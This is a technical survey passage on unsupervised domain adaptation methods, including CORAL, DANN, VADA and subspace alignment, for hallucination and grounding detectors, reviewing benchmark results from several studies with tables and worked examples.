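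Sun and Saenko set the weight so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. In the example above, this would take a weight of nearly 30, and most of the added penalty would come from noise. Malik and colleagues found that reducing the difference between domains too far made joint training unstable, so they gradually reduced the penalty's weight from 1 at the start to 0.54 after a tenth of training and close to 0.01 by the halfway point.

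If the CORAL loss between two source batches is about the same as the loss between a source batch and a target batch, the penalty mostly reflects sampling noise. Larger batches reduce this noise, but they take a lot of memory when inputs run to 1,024 tokens. Two alternatives are to project *h* onto a few dozen directions before computing the covariances, or to keep a running average of each covariance matrix.

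The original CORAL avoids the batch problem because it computes each covariance once from all the available pairs. A team can extract *h* for every source and target pair, transform the source vectors and retrain only the last layer. Sun and colleagues report that the transformation took less than a minute on a laptop for about 3,600 vectors of 4,096 features. It is therefore quick to try before Deep CORAL, though it can't fix an encoder that fails to represent what matters in the target.

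### Aligned subspaces for vision-language models

A method related to CORAL has worked better for another kind of hallucination detector. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which write text about images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. Their detector is a small network that predicts whether an object will be a hallucination from the model's internal state just before it names the object. For MiniGPT-4, they trained the detector on states from 2,716 hallucinated and 2,716 real objects.

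Within its own domain, the detector had an overall error rate above 20%, but its most confident warnings were reliable. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of real objects, it caught almost 20% of hallucinated ones. This reliability largely disappeared on other models and image collections.

Duan and colleagues' alignment method, ComnHallu, restores much of it without labels from the new domain. It centres the internal states in each domain and scales each one to the same length. It then finds the 64 directions with the most variance in each domain, *K*_train and *K*_test, which are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrices. The detector trains on states projected onto *K*_train. At test time, the method projects the new states onto

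*K*_test · (*K*_testᵀ *K*_train),

where the matrix in brackets rotates and rescales the test directions to bring them close to the training ones. This is essentially subspace alignment, one of the older methods that CORAL outperformed in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. Unlike CORAL, it matches the main directions of variation but ignores how much the features vary along each.

The full TruthPrInt system runs the detector while the model is writing. When the detector flags an object, the system goes back to the earlier word in the sentence to which the model gave the lowest confidence and tries the next most likely word. The table gives the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. In every row, the detector was trained only on MiniGPT-4's states.

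| Model writing the descriptions | Ordinary decoding | TruthPrInt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6 | 10.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 13.2 | 3.2 |

These improvements are large, but they are for the whole system, and the table has no version without ComnHallu. The direct evidence for the alignment comes from plots of the ratio between true and false positives, where aligned states transferred better than raw ones. Qwen2-VL's states also have a different length from MiniGPT-4's, which makes the matrix product in the formula undefined, and Duan and colleagues do not explain how they handled this.

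TruthPrInt's task also differs from checking claims against documents. Its detector looks inside the generator for signs that it is about to make something up, and several models trained in similar ways may share these signs. An NLI detector's features have to capture whether a particular date or name matches the evidence. The directions with the most variance may instead reflect topic, length or template, so keeping only the top 64 could discard the information that decides the label. Duan and colleagues also kept the same task, describing images, whereas moving from MNLI to RAG answers changes the task.

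## DANN: features that hide the domain

CORAL compares only the covariances of source and target features, so it misses other differences. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) instead learns how the domains differ by training a small classifier to tell source features from target features. Meanwhile, the encoder learns to produce features on which the classifier does no better than chance. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* and tested it on images.

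The network has three parts. The encoder turns an evidence–claim pair into the pooled vector *h*. The label classifier, which is the detector's ordinary last layer, predicts from *h* whether the claim is grounded. The domain discriminator, usually a small network with one or two hidden layers, predicts from *h* whether the pair came from the source or the target. Source pairs train all three parts. Target pairs have no grounding labels, so they train only the encoder and the discriminator. The finished detector does not need the discriminator, so it runs as fast as before.

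The training objective is

*E* = L_label(source) − λ · L_domain(source and target),

where both losses are cross-entropies and λ is the adversarial weight. The encoder and the label classifier minimise *E*. The discriminator maximises it, which means minimising its own loss, because that loss enters with a minus sign. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing alone.

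### Following the signs through one step

Only the encoder needs an unusual update. The label classifier and the discriminator each descend the gradient of their own loss, but the encoder descends the gradient of L_label and climbs the gradient of L_domain. Ganin and Lempitsky arranged this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass the layer leaves *h* unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise the plain sum L_label + L_domain. (Writing the minus sign into the loss as well would swap the roles, so that the encoder helped to separate the domains and the discriminator learned to be wrong.)

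Suppose *h* is a single number and λ is 0.5. The discriminator computes p(target) = 1/(1 + exp(−*wh*)) with *w* = 2. A target pair has *h* = 1 and a source pair has *h* = −1.

1. The discriminator gives the target pair a 0.88 probability of being from the target and the source pair 0.12. Both answers are right, and each has a loss of −ln 0.88 = 0.13.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is −0.12 for each pair. Descent subtracts the gradient, so *w* grows and the discriminator separates the domains more sharply.
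3. The gradient with respect to *h* is −0.24 for the target pair and +0.24 for the source pair. Ordinary descent would push the two further apart.
4. The reversal layer multiplies these by −0.5, giving +0.12 and −0.12. Descent now moves the target pair down and the source pair up, towards each other.
5. The source pair also has a gradient from its grounding label, which does not pass through the reversal layer. If that gradient is +0.30, the total is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, and the source pair moves down after all.

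A feature that helps to recognise grounded claims may also reveal the domain. In the last step, the encoder keeps such a feature only if the label gradient is larger than the domain gradient, which λ scales.

### How fast to raise the weight

The discriminator starts with random weights, so its first gradients are mostly noise. The usual schedule therefore raises λ from zero:

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10*p*)) − 1,

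where *p* is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at *p* = 0, 0.462 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.987 at *p* = 0.5, so it is nearly at its maximum for the whole second half.

People who fine-tune BERT have used much smaller weights. Karouzos and colleagues tried 1, 0.1, 0.01 and a sigmoid schedule, and used 0.01. Malik and colleagues kept the weight at 0.04. *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Long, Luo and colleagues, 2022) kept the formula but replaced the 10 with a value between 0.05 and 0.2, which gives a final weight of 0.025 to 0.1. Plausibly, smaller weights suit BERT because a pretrained encoder, unlike one trained from scratch, already has useful features to lose. For a grounding detector, searching between 0.01 and 0.1 is more sensible than using the original schedule.

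### What a discriminator loss of 0.693 means

A discriminator that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 per example. This is chance level when batches contain equal numbers of source and target pairs. With 4 source and 32 target pairs per batch, chance level is 0.349, the loss of a discriminator that ignores *h* and always assigns "target" a probability of 8/9. Shu et al. and Leemann et al. instead add the average log-probabilities for the two domains without a minus sign, which makes chance level −2 ln 2, or about −1.386.

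A discriminator can have an average loss of about 0.693 even when it is not guessing at random. If it is 90% confident in every answer and right 73% of the time, its loss is 0.73 × 0.105 + 0.27 × 2.303, or about 0.70. Its error rate of 0.27 corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 0.92, so the domains are still easy to tell apart. A team should therefore log accuracy alongside the loss. It should also train a fresh discriminator on the finished features, since the original may not have kept up with changes in the encoder.

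Even perfectly matched features may not improve the detector. Ganin and Lempitsky argue that under covariate shift, matching the feature distributions would make target accuracy equal to source accuracy. But the covariate shift assumption must hold for the features *h*, and it can fail there even when it holds for the text. The features can match while the labels are arranged differently, as in the four-point example for CORAL. At worst, the encoder places grounded target pairs where the ungrounded source pairs lie, and vice versa, so the detector gets every target claim wrong.

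Even without such a swap, a difference in hallucination rates can cause false alarms. When the feature distributions match exactly, the detector flags the same share of responses in both domains at a given threshold. In RAGTruth question answering, the hallucination rate is 51.2% for Llama-2-7B and 4.4% for GPT-4. With Llama-2-7B as the source and GPT-4 as the target, a detector that is right on 95% of source responses flags at least 46.2% of responses in each domain. Since only 4.4% of target responses are hallucinated, at least 41.8% of target responses are false alarms. A stricter threshold would fix this only if the detector still ranked the hallucinated responses highest, which the training objective does not ensure. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that matching features is not enough when label shares differ, and that work on language has mostly not addressed this problem.

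### Conditional entropy and VADA

Leemann and colleagues also tried adding a conditional entropy loss to their discriminator. It is the average over target pairs of

−*s* ln *s* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the grounding score. The loss is largest at *s* = 0.5 and falls to zero as *s* approaches 0 or 1, so minimising it makes the detector more confident on target text. Under the cluster assumption, this pushes the decision boundary into the gaps between clusters of target claims, as VAT on target text does.

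The loss does not depend on whether a prediction is right. Suppose the detector gives a hallucinated claim a 0.6 probability of not being hallucinated. Raising that score to 0.9 lowers the entropy from 0.673 to 0.325, so the loss improves as the prediction gets worse. With a label, the cross-entropy would have risen from 0.92 to 2.30. If training only pushed all scores away from 0.5 without changing their order, the ranking would be preserved, although a team could no longer pick out doubtful claims for human review. But the loss also changes the encoder, which may move similar claims to the wrong side of 0.5 together.

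Shu and colleagues, from whom Leemann and colleagues took the idea, considered the entropy loss unreliable on its own. A flexible classifier can be confident at every training point and still change its answer just beside it, so the boundary stays inside the cluster. They added VAT to rule out such abrupt changes. The resulting method, Virtual Adversarial Domain Adaptation (VADA), minimises

L_label(source) + λ_d · L_adv + λ_s · VAT(source) + λ_t · [VAT(target) + entropy(target)],

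where L_adv is the domain-adversarial term and each λ is a separate weight. Leemann and colleagues' description pairs the entropy loss with the discriminator but includes no VAT term.

VADA was a response to two objections to DANN, one of which is that matching feature distributions only weakly constrains a powerful encoder. If source and target inputs do not overlap, an encoder with enough capacity can map target inputs to features in any way that reproduces the source distribution, even if this swaps grounded and ungrounded claims. Shu and colleagues tested this on images and found that, in sufficiently deep layers, low source error and closely matched features did not guarantee high target accuracy. VADA's entropy and VAT terms penalize mappings in which the decision boundary cuts through a cluster of target inputs.

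They also object that there may be no classifier that does well in both domains, for example when annotation guidelines differ. Training on source labels then moves the model away from the best target classifier, however well the features match. To address this, Shu and colleagues add a second phase, DIRT-T, which starts from the trained VADA model and drops the source labels and the discriminator. It keeps minimising the two target terms in small steps, penalising the KL divergence between the model's new predictions and those of its previous version.

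VADA improved on earlier methods in nearly all of the paper's experiments, which covered digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and recognizing human activity from Wi-Fi signals. DIRT-T improved on VADA. The cluster assumption suits these tasks better than it suits grounding, since pictures of a stop sign resemble one another more than they resemble pictures of other signs. If evidence–claim pairs cluster by topic instead of by label, VADA would encourage the detector to confidently give every pair on a topic the same label, and DIRT-T would have no source labels to correct this.

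### DANN on language inference and reviews

Malik and colleagues' work on UDApter includes the most informative test of DANN on NLI. They used BERT-base on five MNLI genres, with 69,600 training examples each, and five Amazon review domains, with 1,440 each. This gave 20 transfers per dataset, and they ran each with three seeds. In some models they updated all of BERT's weights, and in others they trained only adapters, which are small modules inserted into a frozen BERT. The table gives average F1.

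| Trained weights | Training method | MNLI | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Source labels only | 74.66 | 83.81 |
| All | DANN | 75.13 | 49.28 |
| Adapters | Source labels only | 74.45 | 83.72 |
| Adapters | DANN | 73.16 | 81.91 |
| All | Target labels | 79.02 | 87.40 |

The paper's main tables compare DANN, with all weights trained, to an adapter trained without domain adaptation (75.13 against 74.45 on MNLI). This mixes the effect of DANN with the effect of training more weights. The like-for-like control is in the appendix, in a column headed "Fully Supervised", where the models learned from source labels according to the caption. Against that control, DANN gained 0.47 points on MNLI, about a ninth of the gain from target labels. With adapters, DANN lost 1.29 points and did worse than its control on 19 of the 20 transfers.

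The average gain of 0.47 points was uneven across transfers. DANN beat its control on 13 transfers, lost on six and tied on one, but most of the total gain came from the four transfers *out of* telephone conversations, where it averaged 2.05 points. The control varied between seeds by as much as 2.4 points on those transfers, so part of the gain may be due to the control scoring low by chance. On the other 16 transfers the average gain was 0.08. On the four transfers *into* telephone conversations, DANN lost about 1 point on average, while further language modelling had its largest lead over UDApter. This makes sense if the difficulty is unfamiliar language, because DANN trains the encoder to make target features resemble source features but doesn't train it to model the target text.

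On Amazon reviews, DANN with all weights trained had an F1 below 40 on nine of the 20 transfers. A classifier that gives every review in a balanced test set the same label has an F1 of 33 when averaged over the two classes, so many of these runs had probably learned almost nothing. Other transfers worked, including clothing to baby products, with an F1 of 85.57. Malik and colleagues call DANN's training "highly unstable", especially with so few examples. They also used one weight for every transfer and avoided extensive tuning.

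Other researchers got weaker results on Amazon reviews. Karouzos and colleagues measured 87.68% accuracy for adversarial training on the twelve pairs of review domains they used to test UDALM, against 89.93% for the source-only control. The adversarial model was worse on every pair. It started from the DAPT model, which scored 90.78% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the adversarial phase lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Long and colleagues found small gains, from 88.74% to 88.91% on the same benchmark and from 60.74% to 61.56% on a harder one that includes neutral reviews. But the standard deviation between runs roughly doubled on both benchmarks, from 0.6 to 1.3 points and from 1.5 to 2.8, and the gains are smaller than that spread.

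To find the cause, Karouzos and colleagues plotted BERT's feature vectors with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close. Adversarial training had drawn source and target reviews tightly together, particularly the positive ones, but it had also distorted the separation between positive and negative target reviews. They saw the same pattern for all twelve pairs. t-SNE plots can misrepresent distances, but the accuracy figures support this reading. The error on *source* reviews had risen too, which means that the encoder had lost features useful for the task in either domain. Ordinary pretraining on target text reduced the distance between domains by about as much without this damage.

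They suggest two explanations. The first is that the losses conflict, since raising the discriminator's loss can also raise the classification loss. The second is that the objective rewards any increase in the discriminator's loss, even past the level of chance. If the discriminator gives the correct domain a probability of only 0.1, its loss is 2.30, far above the chance level of 0.693, but its predictions are reliably wrong, so the features still reveal the domain. Karouzos and colleagues saw this in their runs, and only extensive tuning reduced it. A discriminator that learned as fast as the encoder would quickly correct its reversed predictions, so this problem matters most when the discriminator learns too slowly.

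Domain separation networks, which preserve some domain information, did better in Malik and colleagues' experiments. They give each domain a private encoder for domain-specific features, alongside the shared encoder. They scored 75.53 on MNLI and 84.92 on Amazon reviews, each about a point above the source-only control. Long and colleagues did not use gradient reversal. They found the small change to an input's embeddings that made its domain hardest for a classifier to identify, then trained the encoder to give the original and changed inputs similar vectors. This reached 90.48% and 66.68% on their two review datasets, with less variation between runs than DANN. Nobody has shown that either method's advantage carries over to grounding, where such a change might also obscure the one detail that decides the label.

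### Keeping the encoder and discriminator in balance

A discriminator that is too weak misses real differences between the domains. A linear one, for example, cannot distinguish two clusters from a single cloud with the same mean. In Ganin and Lempitsky's theory, the discriminator must be able to represent every region where two possible label classifiers disagree. They suggest building it from two copies of the label classifier with a small network on top. A detector's label classifier is a single linear layer, so a discriminator with one or two hidden layers should be enough.

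A discriminator that is too strong causes the opposite problem. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) notes that gradient reversal is vulnerable to vanishing gradients. In the one-number example, the gradient for a target pair is (p(target) − 1) · *w*. This is −0.5*w* when p(target) is 0.5 but only −0.001*w* when it is 0.999, so the encoder receives almost no signal when the domains are furthest apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* predicts this early in training if the domains differ greatly, and points to a remedy from generative adversarial networks. The encoder minimises the discriminator's loss with the domain labels swapped, instead of reversing the gradient. The gradient at 0.999 is then 0.999*w*, and gradient descent moves the target pair towards the source.

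A single outlier can also produce too large a gradient when a discriminator with large weights confidently misclassifies it. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a study of speech synthesis, describes capping the discriminator's gradient to prevent this. A cap adds almost no overhead and is worth including from the start.

The number of training steps also needs a limit. Long and colleagues found that DANN's accuracy on the target domain kept falling as training went on and was sensitive to the learning rate. Karouzos and colleagues had to retune the adversarial weight every time they changed the amount of target text, so a team whose logs grow each month cannot assume that last month's weight still works.

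Three quantities, none of which needs target labels, reveal most failures. The table assumes balanced batches.

| Discriminator loss | Discriminator accuracy | Loss on source labels | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 100% | Normal | Overpowered discriminator; the encoder learns little from it |
| Well above 0.69 | Well below 50% | Normal | Reversed answers; the discriminator lags behind |
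| About 0.69 | About 50% | High or rising | Collapse; the encoder is discarding what the task needs |
| About 0.69 | About 50% | Normal | Matched features, or a discriminator too weak to find the difference |

If the encoder collapses completely, it gives every pair nearly the same *h*, so the variance of *h* shrinks towards zero and all grounding scores converge. Partial collapse lowers ROC-AUC on held-out source pairs below that of the source-only control. Instability can be detected only by comparing runs with different seeds.

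The last row of the table also fits a detector that has swapped grounded and ungrounded target claims. None of the three quantities can reveal a swap, but you can detect one with as few as thirty labelled target pairs, because a complete swap would push ROC-AUC far below 0.5.

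## Comparing the four methods on grounding tasks

Most studies of these four methods on text have tested sentiment analysis or transfers between MNLI's genres. For grounding, nearly all the direct evidence comes from Leemann and colleagues' Auto-GDA study. They wanted to show that training on synthetic claims works better than classical adaptation, so they used the classical methods as baselines. They ran 50 tuning trials per dataset for Auto-GDA, but only a coarse grid search for the baselines' penalty weights. This uneven tuning matters less when comparing the baselines with the unadapted detector than when comparing them with Auto-GDA.

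### Four datasets and one detector

The study used four target datasets, all with human labels for testing.

| Dataset | Claims to check | Labelled pairs for tuning | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | Summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and Llama 2 | 125 | 636 |
| RAGTruth question answering (QA) | Answers by the same models | 143 | 875 |
| LFQA-Verification | Long answers by GPT-3.5 and Alpaca to questions that ask for simple explanations | 35 | 65 |
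| SummEdits | GPT-3.5 and human summaries of court documents, sales emails, podcasts and other texts | 60 | 733 |

RAGTruth comes with its own training and test split. For the other two datasets, the researchers kept all claims about the same evidence on one side of the split, so no test document appeared during adaptation.

Every run started from the DeBERTa detector trained on the tasksource collection. DAPT, SiFT (the study's version of VAT) and CORAL each included one pass over MNLI, which supplied the source labels. The table gives ROC-AUC, averaged over three runs for each of these methods. The last row is the target-supervised reference, and the last column leaves out the smallest dataset.

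| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth QA | LFQA-Verification | SummEdits | Mean | Mean without LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted DeBERTa | 0.782 | 0.530 | 0.645 | 0.876 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| DAPT | 0.746 | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.837 | 0.775 | 0.762 |
| SiFT | 0.785 | 0.566 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| CORAL | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.853 | 0.768 | 0.749 |
| Trained on target labels | 0.842 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.885 | 0.877 |

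Each method raised the mean score across four datasets by 0.06 to 0.07, roughly a third of what labels from the target domain added. Leemann and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the methods brought no significant improvement, and the results for individual datasets mostly support that conclusion.

### Why the means mislead

All three methods lowered the detector's score on SummEdits by 0.023 to 0.039, which is more than the 0.022 it gained from target labels. If about half the test claims are hallucinated and the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in a difference between two detectors is about ±0.016 on 733 pairs, so these losses are probably not just sampling error. On RAGTruth summaries, DAPT lowered the score by 0.036 and CORAL by 0.064, while SiFT hardly changed it.

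The gains come from the two question-answering datasets, where the unadapted detector did so badly that almost any further training could help. Its ROC-AUC on RAGTruth QA was 0.530, close to guessing, and using target labels raised it by 0.360.

LFQA-Verification inflates the average gains. It has only 65 test pairs, so a single ROC-AUC is uncertain by about ±0.11, yet it counts for a quarter of each four-dataset mean. Each of its pairs affects the mean as much as 13 pairs from RAGTruth QA. DAPT's three runs also differed widely on this dataset (standard deviation 0.094). Excluding LFQA-Verification reduces the average gain to 0.033 for DAPT, 0.020 for CORAL and 0.003 for SiFT.

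The LFQA gain also seems to have been easy to achieve. Leemann and colleagues fine-tuned the unadapted detector on just the 35 labelled pairs they set aside for tuning, and its ROC-AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.899, higher than any of the three adaptation methods reached.

Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 shows a similar pattern. SiFT raised it from 0.588 to 0.810 on LFQA-Verification and from 0.505 to 0.562 on RAGTruth QA, but slightly lowered it on both summary datasets.

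F1, by contrast, was much lower after adaptation. On RAGTruth QA, it was 0.899 for the unadapted detector, 0.489 for DAPT, 0.487 for CORAL and 0.362 for SiFT. But a detector can match the unadapted score without distinguishing grounded answers from ungrounded ones. Five quite different unadapted models, including GPT-3.5, scored between 0.899 and 0.901 on this dataset. A detector that accepts every answer would get about 0.90 if 82% of the answers were grounded and F1 treated "grounded" as the positive class. The unadapted DeBERTa's balanced accuracy of 0.505 also suggests that it accepted nearly everything.

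SiFT's F1 and balanced accuracy imply that it accepted only about a quarter of the grounded answers and caught about 90% of the hallucinated ones, assuming both metrics use the 0.5 threshold. Its ROC-AUC rose by only 0.036, so training changed the level of the scores far more than their order. Teams should therefore choose the threshold again after adapting a detector, even if the ranking has barely changed.

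### The missing control

The main comparison has no source-only control, so the pass over MNLI might by itself explain the gains on question answering. It might also explain why three very different methods all did slightly worse on SummEdits, since it could have weakened skills that the detector had learned from a much broader collection.

The gains may not require target text. BART-large, another unadapted detector in the study, learned NLI from MNLI alone and scored 0.670 on RAGTruth QA and 0.821 on LFQA-Verification, almost the same as CORAL's 0.677 and 0.822. However, BART-large has a different architecture from DeBERTa, so DeBERTa might respond differently to the same training.

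SiFT is another rough substitute for the control, because its penalty used no target text. It scored higher on LFQA-Verification than DAPT and CORAL, which both used target text. But on RAGTruth QA it scored only 0.566, compared with 0.703 for DAPT and 0.677 for CORAL.

RAGTruth QA is thus the only dataset where target text may have made a real difference. The BART result is evidence against this, and so is DAPT's need to relearn the task from MNLI, because that retraining may have made the detector behave more like an MNLI-only model such as BART. The missing control would help settle the question and would require only one pass over MNLI.

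### A RAGTruth experiment with a control

In a separate experiment on RAGTruth, Leemann and colleagues did include plain fine-tuning on the same source data. They started from a different DeBERTa detector, trained on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. FEVER and VitaminC pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

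This experiment also gives the study's only score for DANN, listed as "domain discriminator". The main comparison leaves DANN out, so there is no DANN result for LFQA-Verification or for SummEdits as a target.

Each column of the table uses different source data. The synthetic RAGTruth data consists of labelled claims that a language model wrote about the target's own documents. All scores are ROC-AUC on RAGTruth.

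| Training method | FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC | SummEdits | Synthetic RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Plain fine-tuning (control) | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.844 |
| CORAL | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.728 |
| SMART (a version of VAT) | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.833 |
| Masked language modelling | 0.680 | 0.577 | 0.731 |
| Domain discriminator (DANN) | 0.603 | 0.712 | 0.746 |

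The methods scored below the control in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was SMART, which gained 0.008 with the first set of source data. That gain and SMART's losses of 0.016 and 0.011 in the other two columns are too small to mean much. The uncertainty in a difference between two scores would be about ±0.02 on a test set like RAGTruth QA, again assuming a correlation of 0.8.

CORAL lost between 0.053 and 0.116. Masked language modelling lost between 0.055 and 0.160, with the largest loss when SummEdits was the source. A few thousand SummEdits pairs may have been too few to restore the NLI skill that masked pretraining had damaged.

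DANN's losses were 0.132, 0.025 and 0.098, with no obvious relation to how closely the source data resembled RAGTruth. The study gives no standard deviations for this table, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from DANN's usual instability.

Plain fine-tuning on synthetic RAGTruth data raised ROC-AUC by 0.109. Every adaptation method reduced that gain, and CORAL and masked language modelling removed all of it. When the source claims are already about the target's documents and imitate its style, these methods have little domain difference left to correct, but they can still damage useful features.

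The study gives the source data for the first column as FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC in the table's heading, but as MNLI in the accompanying text. If the heading is right, the control only repeated data that the detector had already seen, which would explain why its score stayed at 0.735. If the text is right, a pass over MNLI did not change this detector's score. That would be some evidence against MNLI as the explanation for the gains in the main comparison, although the detector there started with a much lower score on RAGTruth QA. Either way, the adaptation methods and the control in this column presumably used the same source data, so the comparison between them still holds.

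CORAL and masked pretraining (DAPT) reached similar scores on RAGTruth in both experiments. In the main comparison, CORAL raised the unadapted detector's average over RAGTruth's two tasks from 0.656 to about 0.70, and DAPT raised it to about 0.72. In the experiment with a control, both methods lowered the score from 0.735 to about 0.68 with the first set of source data. These results suggest that the two methods can improve a poor detector and damage a better one, taking both to roughly the same level. However, the test sets may differ, since Leemann and colleagues do not say which part of RAGTruth the second experiment used.

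### Other penalty weights and later fine-tuning

A badly chosen penalty weight could explain some of the losses, but no setting that Leemann and colleagues tried brought a significant improvement.

The researchers also tested whether adaptation had a delayed benefit. An adapted encoder might represent target text better even if its classifier still makes poor use of those representations. In that case, a few target labels should help the adapted detector more than the original one. The researchers fine-tuned the adapted and original detectors on increasing shares of the labelled target data, and with the same labels, they performed about equally well.

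This result gives a team that plans to collect labels later no reason to run one of these methods first. It also makes it less likely that the encoders had learned something useful that a poor classifier was hiding.

Leemann and colleagues concluded that "traditional UDA methods do not show promise for the NLI task". That is reasonable for the versions they tested but too broad for the methods in general, because those versions had clear weaknesses, such as a VAT penalty that did not use target text. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison on grounding data with stronger versions, so the other available evidence comes from different tasks.

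### WILDS 2.0: more data and more tuning

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested three of the four methods on a larger scale. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, adds unlabelled data to eight datasets, two of which contain text. They tuned each method separately with a random search, using labelled data from validation domains that differed from both the source and the target.

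The Amazon task is to predict star ratings for reviews by new reviewers. The models were trained on 245,502 labelled reviews, and the adaptation methods also used 268,761 unlabelled reviews by the target reviewers. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so predictions are more accurate than this for about nine in ten reviewers.

The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments on news articles. Its score is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of comments, defined by their labels and the identities they mention. The unlabelled data consists of about 1.55 million more comments.

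| Training method | Amazon: 10th-percentile accuracy | CivilComments: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 54.2% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 53.3% | not run |
| DANN | 53.3% | not run |
| Masked language modelling | 53.9% | 65.7% |
| True labels for the unlabelled text as well | 56.4% | 69.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues did not run CORAL or DANN on CivilComments because the labelled and unlabelled comments came from the same distribution, which left nothing to align. Their CivilComments results therefore provide no evidence about how well either method works.

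None of the methods beat source-only training on either task, but the differences are small. On Amazon, CORAL and DANN scored 0.9 points below source-only training. Reviewers in the test set have an average of 75 reviews, and at that number one more correct prediction raises a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, which is more than the gap. On CivilComments, masked language modelling scored 0.9 points below source-only training, but the standard deviations between runs were larger, at 2.3 and 1.6 points respectively.

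There was also little to gain, since true labels for all the unlabelled text added only 2.2 points on Amazon and 2.8 on CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that masked language modelling failed because BERT's original training text was fairly similar to reviews and online comments. They also note that both tasks measure performance on particular groups of people or comments, not on an entirely new kind of text. The shift from MNLI to long RAG prompts is larger, so these results are only weak evidence about grounding.

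The WILDS image results are stronger evidence against CORAL and DANN. On satellite photographs, source-only training had a worst-region accuracy of 34.8%, and adding true labels for the unlabelled images raised it to 58.7%. CORAL reached 34.1% and DANN 34.6%, so neither closed any of that gap. Sagawa and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets in all, of images, text and molecules, and both had a lower average score than source-only training on every one.

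The CORAL implementation penalised differences in means as well as covariances, so Deep CORAL's usual failure to align means does not explain its poor results. A coding mistake is unlikely to explain DANN's results, because the same implementation beat source-only training on a standard benchmark for adapting from photographs to sketches. CORAL did not beat source-only training on that benchmark, which makes its results somewhat harder to interpret.

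### Newer tests on text

DANN has also done poorly when the target contains classes that are absent from the source. In *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to classify news headlines, product reviews and user requests. DANN did worse than the four methods, including UDALM, that they chose for their main comparison. A grounding detector has the same two classes in every domain, so it avoids much of the difficulty that this benchmark measures.

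Leemann and colleagues tried a conditional entropy loss alongside DANN but give no separate score for it. Results on self-training are relevant because it rewards confidence in a similar way. The model labels the target texts on which it is most confident, then trains on those labels. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested this with BERT on six transfers between hate-speech datasets, and mean ROC-AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. In WILDS, a form of self-training also scored below source-only training on Amazon reviews, at 52.3%. The hate-speech datasets define hate differently, so some of the model's confident answers could be wrong under the target's definition even if they are right under the source's.

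The most favourable recent results for feature alignment come from Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*. They froze several encoders and trained a small network on top of each to classify sentiment. The labelled source data were product and restaurant reviews, and the targets were film reviews and financial news. They tested DANN and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kind of feature-matching penalty UDApter uses.

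On film reviews, the methods made almost no difference. For each encoder, all six combinations of training losses scored within 0.006 macro-F1 of each other, and source-only training was best or tied for best. On financial news, the results depended heavily on the encoder. Qwen3-Embedding is a family of general-purpose encoders, and FinBERT is BERT further pretrained on financial text.

| Training method | Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion parameters | FinBERT |
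|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |

The smallest encoder gained 0.328 from combining DANN and MMD, whereas FinBERT lost 0.106 with DANN alone. Tran and colleagues interpret this to mean that alignment helps when an encoder lacks knowledge of the target domain and can damage that knowledge when the encoder already has it. The grounding results partly fit this pattern, since adaptation seemed to help DeBERTa on RAGTruth QA, where it started near chance, and hurt it on SummEdits, where it already did well.

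The financial results, however, are weak evidence. The test set has only 93 sentences, and the methods had already used those sentences, without labels, during adaptation. Each score in the table comes from a single run. The smallest encoder's starting score of 0.309 is below the 0.379 that a classifier would get by labeling every sentence positive, so much of the encoder's gain may come from correcting a skewed threshold. FinBERT may also have seen some of the test sentences during pretraining.

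The procedure was unstable with an even larger Qwen3 encoder, which has 8 billion parameters. When Tran and colleagues trained its classifier directly for financial news with DANN, MMD and a third loss, macro-F1 averaged 0.428 over three runs. When they adapted it to film reviews first, the same losses gave 0.944 in a single run.

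## Finding out why adaptation did not help

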